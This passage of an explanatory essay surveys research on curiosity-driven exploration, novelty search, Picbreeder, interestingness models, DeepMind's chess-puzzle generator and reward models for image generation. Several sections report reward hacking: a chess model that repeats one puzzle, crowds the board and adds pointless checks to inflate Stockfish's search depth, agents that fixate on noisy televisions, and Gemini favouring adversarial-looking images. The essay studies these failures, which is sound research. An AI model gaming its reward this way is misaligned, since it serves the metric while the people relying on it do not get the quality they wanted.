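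Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television showing static and never leaves, because it can't predict the next frame. Schmidhuber addressed this in 1991 by rewarding the agent for decreases in its prediction error, which is the idea behind compression progress.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

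Measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, so it is hard to use at scale. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, therefore kept prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network has fixed random weights and converts each game screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network is trained to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is large for an unfamiliar screen and shrinks as the predictor trains on similar ones. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the prediction doesn't depend on random events.

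They tested the method on Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a maze of rooms, and the next reward may be hundreds of steps away. The same algorithm averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it. An average human player scores 4,753.

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next had an average score of only 400, because it found the game's equivalent of a noisy television, a source of randomness that kept producing rewards. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in a moment later. The agent therefore went back and forth between two rooms.

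When Burda and colleagues trained the agent on the bonus alone, without the score, it still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. It also scored points by collecting the keys it needed to reach new rooms, but it stopped pursuing points once this became repetitive. Agents that were also trained on the score would collect all the points they could reliably get, then jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in an agent's experience and continue to look new.

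Random network distillation did not solve the noisy-television problem. Each frame of static has a fixed target, but the frame is new, so the predictor has not trained on it. In the maze used in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. Watching still earned the agent the largest bonuses, and it did no better at the maze than an agent with no curiosity bonus.

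### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the goal from the search altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves a population of neural networks instead of training one by reinforcement learning:

1. Let each network control a robot, and record the robot's behaviour, such as where it ends up.
2. Score each behaviour by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and an archive of past behaviours.
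3. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score passes a threshold.
4. Breed from the highest-scoring networks, with random changes, and repeat.

The score in the second step is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x. In the maze experiment, distance was the squared distance between the places where two robots stopped. If k is 2, a robot that stops one unit from each of its two nearest neighbours scores 1, and a robot that stops ten units from each scores 100. Getting close to the goal earns nothing extra.

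The rival search rewarded robots for finishing near the goal. The mazes had dead ends that ran towards the goal, so a robot that followed one scored well but got stuck, while the real route first led away from it. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a Chinese finger trap, which people escape by pushing their fingers further in. As a check, they ran the search with random scores. The table shows how many runs reached the goal.

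| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, while the goal-based search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than rewarding robots at random. In a test with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance.

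The last row of the table shows that the method depends on the maze being closed. With two walls gone, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. In the closed maze, it could keep finding new places only by getting better at steering around walls.

Novelty search also depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's final position, because position matters for reaching a goal. When they recorded only its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Choosing a description would be harder in a search for novel poems, since two poems can differ in their letters, metre or subject.

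A program can also learn how to measure difference. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a system that searches for spaceship designs that are far apart according to an autoencoder, a network that compresses each design and reconstructs it. The system then trains the autoencoder further, which changes what counts as different in the next round. This comes close to Schmidhuber's theory, because the most distant designs force the compressor to change most.

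### Picbreeder

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name, launched in 2008, where people bred images. A small neural network generated each image by computing a colour for each point from its position. A user picked one or more images from a page as parents, and the site randomly changed their networks to produce the next page. Users could publish images they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from those.

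With no target set, some images evolved from unlikely ancestors. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Somebody trying to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face. The paper also notes that evolution failed when researchers set existing Picbreeder images as targets. Results from Picbreeder and novelty search led Woolley and Stanley to ask, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, whether setting an objective in advance has a hidden drawback.

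But Picbreeder drops only the fixed goal, while novelty search also drops any judgement of quality. Novelty search chooses which candidates reproduce by a formula that doesn't measure their quality. In Picbreeder, people decide which images to breed, which to publish and which published images to develop further. Human taste therefore guides every step, much as in Sims's program, but with a crowd of judges instead of one. This makes Picbreeder evidence against fixing a target in advance, but not much evidence about whether a search can do without taste. Woolley and Stanley later combined the two approaches by having a person pick out interesting behaviours in a maze, assisted by novelty search.

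### The Creator and the Appraiser

Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, used a reward close to Schmidhuber's to generate images. One component, the Creator, makes an image and another, the Appraiser, learns from it. The Appraiser starts with some prediction error on the image, L₀. It then takes a few training steps on that image alone, which leaves an error of L_T. The Creator's reward is the improvement:

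reward = L₀ − L_T

An image earns little if it is already familiar to the Appraiser, because L₀ is low, or if the Appraiser can't learn it, because L_T stays high. The images that earn the most are unfamiliar at first and quick to learn. The Appraiser resets after each image, so it always starts with the same knowledge.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would receive only the final number and have to find out by trial and error what raises it. Ren instead uses a meta-gradient, a gradient calculated through another network's learning. It shows how a small change to the Creator's input would alter what the Appraiser learns, and so which way to move the input. The Creator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many steps, and Ren's method adjusts its input at each step. The model's weights stay fixed, so the method searches among images the model could already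 produce.

Ren first tried this on small images of handwritten digits. The Creator was a model trained to draw digits, and the Appraiser was an autoencoder. The simple reward was too high for visual noise, because the initial error is so large that a little training can reduce it considerably without finding any structure. Ren therefore multiplied the reward by two factors. One is highest when the initial error is near a chosen value, and the other falls as the remaining error rises. In Schmidhuber's theory noise gets no reward, but here the designer had to specify how unfamiliar an image should be.

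With these factors, the reward was higher for Korean and Greek letters, which the Appraiser had never seen, than for noisy digits with the same initial error. The Creator produced coherent shapes made of pen-like strokes, and at the strongest setting the shapes no longer matched any digit. Ren also tried pushing images away from typical digits without rewarding learnability, which produced broken shapes that were unfamiliar to the Appraiser and that it could not learn.

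The second experiment used Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts, as the Creator. The Appraiser was CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, with a small trainable adapter on the text side. The reward was how much the match improved after a few steps of training the adapter. Ren's method adjusted the Creator's input, the numerical form of the prompt. The prompt "a photo of a lion" produced a lion in the form of autumn leaves. A cheeseburger became a sunset landscape, and a daisy's petals dissolved into strokes of ink.

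Ren chose those examples by hand, but also tested 20 prompts with two other models as judges. One checked whether the subject was still recognisable. The other measured how far each recognisable image was from the nearest of 1,000 ordinary Stable Diffusion images for the same prompt. For comparison, Ren ran Stable Diffusion set to follow the prompt less closely, and also ran ProCreate, an earlier method that pushes images away from a set of reference images.

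| Method | Subject recognisable | Median distance from ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Stable Diffusion | 96% | 0.11 |
| Weaker pull towards the prompt | 64% | 0.47 |
| Creator and Appraiser, smallest adapter | 62% | 0.41 |
| ProCreate, medium strength | 28% | 0.58 |
| Creator and Appraiser, second-smallest adapter | 27% | 0.53 |
| Creator and Appraiser, largest adapter | 7% | 0.66 |

On these two measures, weakening the prompt did slightly better than the Creator and Appraiser with the smallest adapter, and ProCreate did slightly better than the version with the second-smallest. Ren describes many of the other methods' images as blurry or flat and finds those from the Creator and Appraiser more varied in colour, texture and composition. This may be right, but it is Ren's own assessment of the samples.

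The clearest gain was in speed. The most unusual of 1,000 ordinary images was typically 0.52 away from the others, nearly as far as the images made with the second-smallest adapter. By Ren's timings, drawing 1,000 ordinary images takes about 14 minutes, while the new method produces a recognisable unusual image about every 29 seconds. As with pass@k, the method makes a previously rare output much more common.

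Ren acknowledges that nobody tested whether people find the images creative. The digit experiment compared methods using the same two errors that make up the reward, so it shows little more than that the optimisation worked. Because the Appraiser keeps no record of earlier images, it would reward the hundredth leaf lion as much as the first. Ren suggests adding a memory in future work, and limits the claim to perceptual value, leaving out whether a creation is useful.

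### Learning that nobody needs

Schmidhuber argues that interest can stand in for value because regularities found in the past usually help to predict the future, so a curious agent should get better at whatever task it meets later. The experiments give this some support, since agents scored points in Montezuma's Revenge and robots reached the end of a maze without any reward for doing so. But in both cases the environment's designers had tied novelty to success. The game hides new rooms behind doors that need keys, and the keys earn points. The maze has few new places to reach except by learning to navigate it. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's walls, novelty search nearly always failed.

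An agent can also keep making real progress on patterns that nobody cares about. Suppose it draws a hundred grids in which the third cell always matches the nineteenth. Its compressor learns the rule and saves one bit per grid, so the agent earns a reward of 100. It can then do the same with each of the other 299 pairs of cells, and then with rules about three or four cells. This differs from the noisy television problem because each rule is a real regularity that the agent didn't know before.

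In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) call such tasks learnable but uninteresting. Their example is an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. They argue that attempts to fix this with a better formula for interestingness have repeatedly failed because the agent satisfies the formula without doing anything interesting.

The objection seems to me decisive against curiosity as a complete substitute for a measure of quality.

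Compression progress measures what one observer learns, and an observer with no human concerns will learn many things people don't want. Curiosity can still be useful for searching, provided something else judges the results.

### Models of human interest

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, reasoning that people have written a great deal about what they find interesting or boring. Their system, OMNI, first selects tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. Given a list of tasks the agent already does well, the language model then predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI cuts the sampling weight of the ones it predicts are boring to a thousandth.

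They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 generated the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all | Crafter, interesting | BabyAI | Kitchen |
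|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did nearly as well as a filter that already had the researchers' answers. But telling "collect wood" from "collect seven wood" is much easier than telling a good story from a dull one. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) adds a later check, in which a model compares each generated task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

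*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies a similar idea to creative writing. Quality-diversity algorithms look for the best example of each kind instead of one best example overall. For short stories about a spy and a politician, the researchers set up a table with one axis running from romance to horror and the other from a happy ending to a tragic one. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored story and has a language model write a variation. A language model rates the new story's quality and places it on the two axes. The algorithm stores the new story in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-rated one.

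After 2,000 rounds, this method had filled more of the table with highly rated stories than searches that didn't use the table, including one that optimized only for quality. Human readers agreed reasonably well with the model's ratings. But the search looks for variety only along the axes the researchers named, so it doesn't reward other kinds of originality.

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it, and propose correcting it with regular human feedback. Earle and colleagues saw some of these faults when they rebuilt Picbreeder with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads images and text, in place of the human users. The model chose the parent images, published images and rated them, with no goal beyond its own preferences. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions.

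With the default settings, the archives filled with dozens of slight variations on the same forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Agents that could see their previous ten steps often converged on images of soda can lids. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the project's website, shows one run in which every image on the top-rated list is a can lid with a perfect score of 5.

Earle and colleagues got more variety by giving the model up to 1,000 different personalities. They measured variety by having Gemini caption each image and calculating how much the captions differed in meaning. The archives scored 0.734, about the same as the human archive's 0.730. Yet 10 to 20 percent of the images were dense, mostly grey patterns that the researchers could not interpret. They suspect that these work like adversarial images, which draw a strong response from a model but mean nothing to a person. Gemini had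 selected these patterns for breeding and publication, and its captions for them then counted towards the variety score.

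## DeepMind's chess puzzles and a hand-written reward for creativity

A chess puzzle is a position in which the solver has to find the best move. A chess engine, a program that analyses positions, can check whether a puzzle has only one solution, but people have to judge whether the solution is beautiful or surprising. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to train a neural network to compose creative puzzles, using a reward that a program could calculate. Unlike a curiosity reward, theirs was meant to measure quality, using formulas based on ideas from chess books.

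In one of the project's puzzles, White has rooks on f6 and f7, close to Black's king on g8. (Columns are lettered a to h from White's left, and rows are numbered 1 to 8 from White's side.) White's queen is far away on a7, and White's king is exposed to checks. The winning move is to put the f6 rook on g6 with check, which lets Black capture either rook. After Black takes one, White moves the queen back to the corner square a1 and lets Black take the other. The queen then moves up the long diagonal to f6, a white bishop moves to h6, and Black can prevent immediate checkmate only by giving up its queen.

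### Four criteria

Feng and colleagues look for uniqueness, counter-intuitiveness, novelty and aesthetics.

Uniqueness means that one move is clearly better than all the others. They check this with Stockfish, a strong open-source engine that evaluates positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write out the formula that converts an evaluation into a winning chance between −1 and 1:

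winning chance = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1

The best move's winning chance must exceed the second-best move's by at least 0.5. Suppose the best move puts White the equivalent of three pawns ahead and the second-best leaves the game level. The chances are 0.502 and 0, so the position just passes. If the best move puts White nine pawns ahead and the second-best five, the chances are 0.93 and 0.73, and the position fails because either move should win. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate within 15 moves, the rule is instead that no other line may lead to checkmate.

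The rook puzzle has tempting alternatives that fail, as the chess columnist Luke McShane shows in *AI puzzles* (2025). For example, if White moves the queen to a1 immediately, Black's queen takes White's bishop.

A counter-intuitive move looks bad at first but turns out to be best. Feng and colleagues use a shallow engine search as a rough stand-in for a player's first impression and a deep search as a stand-in for how good the move really is. Their main measurement is the critical depth, the search depth at which Stockfish first picks the move it finally settles on. A move picked at depth 2 is probably obvious, while one that needs depth 20 is hard to find, at least for Stockfish.

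DeepMind's researchers measure novelty partly by how much one chess position differs from another. They write each position as a line of text in a standard notation, then count the characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one line into the other, which is roughly the number of pieces that differ. They also compare the solutions and measure how unpredictable each position was to the model that generated it.

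For aesthetics, they wrote small programs that detect 43 themes, most of them from chess books. The themes include the sacrifice and underpromotion, in which a player whose pawn reaches the far side of the board exchanges it for a piece weaker than a queen.

The basic reward was based only on uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness. After the model started repeating itself, Feng and colleagues made novelty a condition for earning the reward. Aesthetics was never part of the reward, because they ran the theme detectors only on finished puzzles.

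### The reward

The policy is a 200-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. It writes a position one character at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next character. Feng and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 4.4 million puzzles that the chess website Lichess had extracted from its users' games. When they skipped this stage and began reinforcement learning with a randomly initialized network, it could not even produce a valid board.

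After the imitation stage, the model received a reward for each complete position:

- 1 if the position is legal, has a unique solution and is counter-intuitive enough
- 0 if it is legal but fails either test
- −2 if it is illegal

Selkee and colleagues give the formula for counter-intuitiveness as:

score = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (captured material / 9)

The score must be at least 0.1. Captured material is the value of any piece that the solution's first move takes, using the standard values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The formula subtracts this value because players look at captures first, so a winning capture is rarely surprising.

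If Stockfish finds the solution at depth 15 and the move captures a knight, the score is 0.24 − 0.033 = 0.207, which passes. If Stockfish finds it at depth 6 and the move captures a pawn, the score is 0.096 − 0.011 = 0.085, which fails. A move that captures nothing passes at depth 7 or deeper, and one that captures a queen passes at depth 13 or deeper.

The reward is the same however far a position exceeds the threshold. A puzzle that Stockfish solves at depth 8 gets the same reward as one it solves only at depth 40, so training pushes the model to exceed the threshold more often, but not by a wider margin. The researchers used the score itself only later, to rank finished puzzles.

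### Fitting the score to human examples

Feng and colleagues derived the weights of 0.8 and 0.1 from 84 training positions, which they picked by hand from chess books, Lichess and the model's early output. They considered 39 of these appealingly counter-intuitive and the other 45 not. They then tried different weights for more than a dozen measurements, in steps of 0.1, and looked for the combination that best ranked the 39 above the 45. In the formula they chose, only critical depth and captured material had nonzero weights.

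They scored each ranking by its average precision. For each good example, they calculated the share of examples that were good from the top of the ranking down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of those shares. A ranking that runs good, bad, good scores (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

On a separate set of 41 test examples, 21 good and 20 bad, the chosen formula scored 0.74, compared with an average of about 0.55 for a random order. A formula based on simpler measurements, such as whether the move gives check, also scored 0.55. Ranking by uniqueness alone scored 0.38, so having a single solution did not indicate that people would find a puzzle surprising.

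The formula therefore reflects human judgement to some extent, but the evidence is weak. There were only 41 test examples, and Feng and colleagues used them to choose between formulas, so the score of 0.74 is slightly inflated. Critical depth alone also scored 0.74, so the reward for counter-intuitiveness is very nearly a measure of how long one engine takes to find a move.

That may be closer to difficulty than to creativity. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score correlated at 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty ratings and at 0.02 with their popularity among users. Feng and colleagues also mention earlier work by Iqbal, whose program Chesthetica scores chess positions for beauty. Iqbal found that these scores did not rise with the time an engine needed to solve a position.

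Human players also disagree about this. In one theme from the literature, "king on tour", the king marches far from safety, which most players instinctively avoid. Some experts find such puzzles creative because they defy normal strategy, while others find them dull because they require so much calculation. Feng and colleagues suggest that future versions could use Maia, an engine designed to play like a human, to better match what surprises people.

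### How the model exploited the reward

In the first experiments, the average reward climbed towards 1 within several hundred training steps. Nearly every position the model wrote was a qualifying puzzle, but it was the same puzzle each time. This extreme mode collapse was possible because the basic reward scores each position separately. With further training, the model produced mostly illegal positions.

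Feng and colleagues were already giving the model a bonus for varied choices. When they raised the bonus enough to prevent the collapse, the model filled the board with dense clusters of pieces, and its average reward never rose above zero.

They had more success with a filter. A qualifying puzzle now earned its reward only if it also differed enough from the others in its batch and from a sample of earlier successes, which they kept in a store. It took several attempts to get the filter right:

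1. Rejecting positions that the model itself found too predictable slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.
2. Requiring a distance of at least six edits between positions produced the first stable run. But the model learned to rearrange irrelevant pieces while keeping the same tactic and the same solution.
3. Comparing the first move of the solution as well closed that loophole.

With all three conditions, training stayed stable for about 5,000 steps. After that, reward and variety began to swing in opposite directions, as if the model were alternating between the two goals.

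The store resembles the archive in Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, except that a position has to qualify as a puzzle before its novelty counts. The store also keeps changing which positions earn a reward. When Feng and colleagues stopped updating the model but kept sampling from it, they found fewer and fewer new puzzles, and eventually almost none. They describe the training as a continuing search in which the model adapts to the puzzles it has already produced.

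The second problem was extra pieces. A board with three black knights or two white queens can be legal, since pawns can promote, but it rarely occurs in real games. Crowded boards earned more reward and were more varied, so the model produced more of them as training went on. Eventually more than 30 percent of its positions had more pieces of some kind than a standard chess set. Feng and colleagues gave such positions a reward of zero, which cut the share to about 5 percent but also ruled out some reasonable positions with a promoted queen.

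The researchers also used a KL penalty and mixed in puzzles from a set of 100,000 qualifying Lichess positions to keep the model close to real games. Both measures limited how far the search could go. For comparison, they ran an evolutionary search that added and removed pieces at random, without requiring the positions to be realistic. It reached stranger positions, many of them chaotic, and the researchers put the best in a separate part of the project's booklet.

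Pointless checks were the hardest problem to fix. If the losing side can give a series of checks, each one forces a reply and delays the real idea. Stockfish then has to search deeper to find it, which raises the critical depth without making the puzzle seem more creative to a human solver. The model was exploiting the engine that calculated its reward. Feng and colleagues say that the diversity filter and the realism measures helped, but they had no specific remedy. Their booklet has a section of puzzles from the trained model that Stockfish finds unusually hard, probably because the boards are so crowded.

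A designer could subtract points for checks, as the formula already does for captures. But this would also penalise the rook puzzle, whose first move is a check, and the model might find another way to delay the engine.

### What training changed

Before reinforcement learning, 0.22 percent of the model's positions qualified as puzzles. Afterwards, 2.5 percent did. The table breaks this down.

| Source of positions | Unique solution | Share of unique positions that are counter-intuitive | Qualify on both tests |
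|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles | 95.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Model after imitation | 23.4% | 0.9% | 0.22% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | about 20% | about 12% | 2.5% |

The share of positions with a unique solution barely changed, even though the reward required one. The gain came almost entirely from counter-intuitiveness. Among positions with a unique solution, about one in eight now passed that test, up from about one in a hundred. Lichess puzzles are a demanding comparison in one way, because Lichess had already removed positions without a unique solution. But the comparison also favours the model, because only the model was trained to produce positions that delay Stockfish.

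Training made a rare output much more common, as it did with the language models trained on mathematics. Feng and colleagues did not test whether training also made new kinds of puzzle possible.

The themes mostly survived training, although nothing in the reward protected them. Three named checkmate patterns did disappear from the trained model's puzzles: Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate. Feng and colleagues traced this to the threshold for counter-intuitiveness, which none of the Lichess examples of these patterns met, so the reward did not encourage the model to produce them. The reward gives nothing for elegance alone, although a player may enjoy an elegant checkmate without being surprised by it.

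Rewarding the model for themes would have been risky because the theme detectors made many mistakes. One theme is the attacking withdrawal, a retreat that strengthens an attack. The first detector flagged a rook that retreated to prevent checkmate, which is ordinary defence. After a correction, it flagged a bishop that retreated because Black was about to lose it. The final version still flagged a knight move that fitted the definition but had little to do with the point of the puzzle. A model rewarded for themes could have filled its puzzles with moves like this, and the researchers could not find a way to measure whether a theme was central to a puzzle.

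### Ratings by eight players

Feng and colleagues asked eight strong players to rate 40 puzzles on a scale from 0 to 3. Ten came from chess books, ten from Lichess, ten from the trained model through automatic selection, and ten from the booklet, a collection that people had chosen from the project's output. Every puzzle had to pass the uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness tests, and each source had the same mix of seven themes. The players saw the puzzles in random order.

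| Source | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booklet | 2.48 ± 0.25 | 2.56 ± 0.24 | 2.12 ± 0.20 | 2.59 ± 0.33 |
| Books | 2.39 ± 0.39 | 2.22 ± 0.30 | 2.05 ± 0.20 | 2.74 ± 0.45 |
| Trained model, automatic selection | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 1.96 ± 0.19 | 1.98 ± 0.19 | 2.28 ± 0.38 |
| Lichess | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 1.49 ± 0.17 | 1.70 ± 0.18 | 2.53 ± 0.41 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. The booklet's puzzles scored only 0.09 higher for creativity than those in the books, a gap far smaller than either standard deviation, so the study does not show that they are more creative than human compositions. Even the trained model's range for creativity overlaps slightly with that of Lichess. The differences in fun are clearer, with the trained model's range entirely above that of Lichess and the booklet's entirely above the trained model's.

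The comparison between Lichess and the trained model is the best test of what reinforcement learning achieved. Feng and colleagues took a million positions from each, ranked those with the right themes by the counter-intuitiveness score, and used the top ones. Because the selection method was the same, the gain of 0.40 in creativity probably reflects what the model learned to produce. But the trained model had the lowest realism rating of the four.

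The booklet scored another 0.38 points for creativity, but people did much of the selection. The researchers ranked about 4 million positions generated by the project's models by reward. Chess players at Google found the top positions generally creative and fun, but below the standard of chess books. Many involved brute calculation, very long checkmates or repeated exchanges of pieces. The researchers then added the theme detectors and reviewed the 50 highest-scoring positions for each theme, with help from players rated 2200 to 2300 by the international chess federation.

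If they did this for all 43 themes, they looked at no more than 2,150 positions. The reward and the detectors had therefore removed more than 99.9 percent of the candidates, which no group of players could have done by hand. People then identified the good puzzles among those left, which the reward could not do.

The study doesn't show exactly how much the reward and the players' selection each contributed. The booklet drew on several generators, including models that had received no reinforcement learning, so its lead over the automatic selection isn't due only to human choice. It would have been useful to have the same players also choose from the top 50 Lichess puzzles for each theme. If their selection had scored as highly as the booklet, most of the credit would belong to the players. Without that test, I think the fairest reading is that the reward made good puzzles easier to find,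 but people still had to pick them out.

### Reviews by three chess authors

For *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025), Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues sent the booklet to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and to the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, and asked them to choose their favourites and explain the appeal. All three praised the rook puzzle. Avni admired the long queen move, which attacks and defends at once. Levitt liked the paradox of the opening sacrifice and said that the queen move is hard to see because it is so unusual. Sadler thought the pattern was very like an engine's play and tricky for humans to spot.

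Their other choices did not overlap. Avni highlighted three more puzzles, Levitt two and Sadler three. Levitt's were endgames that he considered close to the standard of composed studies. Sadler liked positions that could arise from sensible play, and lost interest when pieces stood on absurd squares or when a complicated solution won only a pawn. Because their tastes differed, a single score for creativity cannot match all three.

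Some of the novelty they found would not have shown up in a count of edits. Sadler picked out a puzzle that combines an underpromotion with a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. He could not remember seeing the two together. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, because it combines two old ideas. Edit distance compares how the pieces are arranged, so it could rate two puzzles as very different even if they share an old idea, and could miss a new idea in a puzzle that looks like an existing one.

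The reviewers also had reservations. They found some positions trivial and others unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. They wanted more complex side variations and stronger resistance from the losing side. Levitt said the endgame compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level" but showed the potential to reach it.

These reviews are weaker evidence than the ratings for comparing machine and human puzzles, because the reviewers saw a selected collection and had to name favourites. Feng and colleagues had also used books by two of the reviewers, Avni and Levitt (the latter with a co-author), as sources for both the training examples and the themes, so it is not very surprising that these two found qualities they valued in the puzzles. McShane, writing independently in *The Spectator*, saw intriguing features in many of the puzzles but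 judged them "no match for the work of talented human composers" for now.

### A follow-up with diffusion models

In September 2026, Selkee and colleagues, at Aalto University and Google DeepMind, published a version that gives the user more control. Their masked diffusion model starts with every part of the position hidden and fills in the parts over many steps, in no fixed order. A user can therefore place a few pieces, name a theme such as a fork or a pin, or specify the winning move, and let the model complete the rest. Selkee and colleagues also published their model's weights. Feng and colleagues had not released their code, which relied heavily on internal infrastructure.

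The model also learned to predict the best move while it generated the board. This raised the share of positions with a unique solution from 39.2 to 43.7 percent, before any reinforcement learning. Selkee and colleagues then tried two rewards, both of which required a unique solution, enough variety and a match with the requested theme. For positions that passed, the formulas were:

first run: reward = 10 × counter-intuitiveness score, or 0 if the score is negative

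second run: reward = 1 + 20 × counter-intuitiveness score

In the second run, the winning move also had to match the move the model had been given or had predicted. The results went in opposite directions.

| Model | Unique solution | Share of unique positions that are counter-intuitive | Qualify on both tests | Unique and on theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% | 22.4% |
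| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% | 16.4% |
| Second run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% | 42.3% |

The reward formulas may explain the contrast between the runs. In the second run, a typical position with a unique solution and the right theme had a counter-intuitiveness score of about 0.008 and earned about 1.16. A position that just reached the threshold of 0.1 earned 3, less than three times as much, and was far rarer. Under the first formula, the same positions would earn 0.08 and 1, so the rarer one would earn more than twelve times as much. The second formula therefore made it worthwhile to produce many easy puzzles on the right theme. The runs also differed in other settings, so the formula may not explain the whole contrast.

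Selkee and colleagues preferred the second model because they wanted practice puzzles that matched a user's request, and a player who wants to practise forks may be happy with an easy one. The second run made the model worse by the 2025 project's standard, because the model then produced barely half as many qualifying puzzles. Both judgements rest on the engine's measurements, not on players' ratings.

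Collapse remained a problem in the first run. The variety of the positions began to fall sharply after about 3,000 steps, so Selkee and colleagues used the model from step 3,500. For the second run, they chose parts of the winning move at random and made the model build a position around them, which forced it to produce different solutions. Training then continued for 25,000 steps with no clear collapse, but puzzles on similar themes still tended to share the same idea, although the moves were different.

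## Image generators trained on scores for beauty

Feng and colleagues could write a formula for a surprising chess move, but nobody has a comparable one for a beautiful picture. Designers of image generators instead collect people's choices between pictures, train a network to predict those choices, and use its output as the reward.

### From choices to scores

A person sees two pictures made from the same written prompt and picks the better one, without having to put a number on either. From many such choices, a network called a reward model learns to give each picture a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

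probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores predict that people will split evenly between two pictures. A lead of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring picture 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88 percent. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

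During training, the network scores both pictures in a pair, and the formula uses the scores to give the probability of the choice the person made. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen picture scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the scores of chosen pictures relative to rejected ones. Reward models built on CLIP, the picture-and-text matcher from Ren's experiments, have needed between 137,000 and 798,000 human choices, according to *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026).

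*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models' predictions with four sets of human choices. The best model, HPSv3, matched people's choices 75 percent of the time on average, and an older one, ImageReward, 65 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the mismatch arises because people do not always choose consistently.

### Training a generator on the score

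Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to diffusion models and similar image generators. It adds randomness at some generation steps, so the same prompt produces different pictures. Kao and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each prompt, and the reward model scored them as a group.

Another method, ReFL, relies on the reward model being a neural network. Like Ren's method, it calculates which small changes would raise the score, but it uses the result to adjust the generator's weights. Some researchers suspect that this makes flaws in the reward easier to exploit.

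With either method, the reward model usually stays fixed while the generator changes. As training continues, the new pictures look less like the ones people judged, so there is less reason to trust the scores.

### What each reward produced

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for about 3,000 steps and compared the results. They tested three rewards separately:

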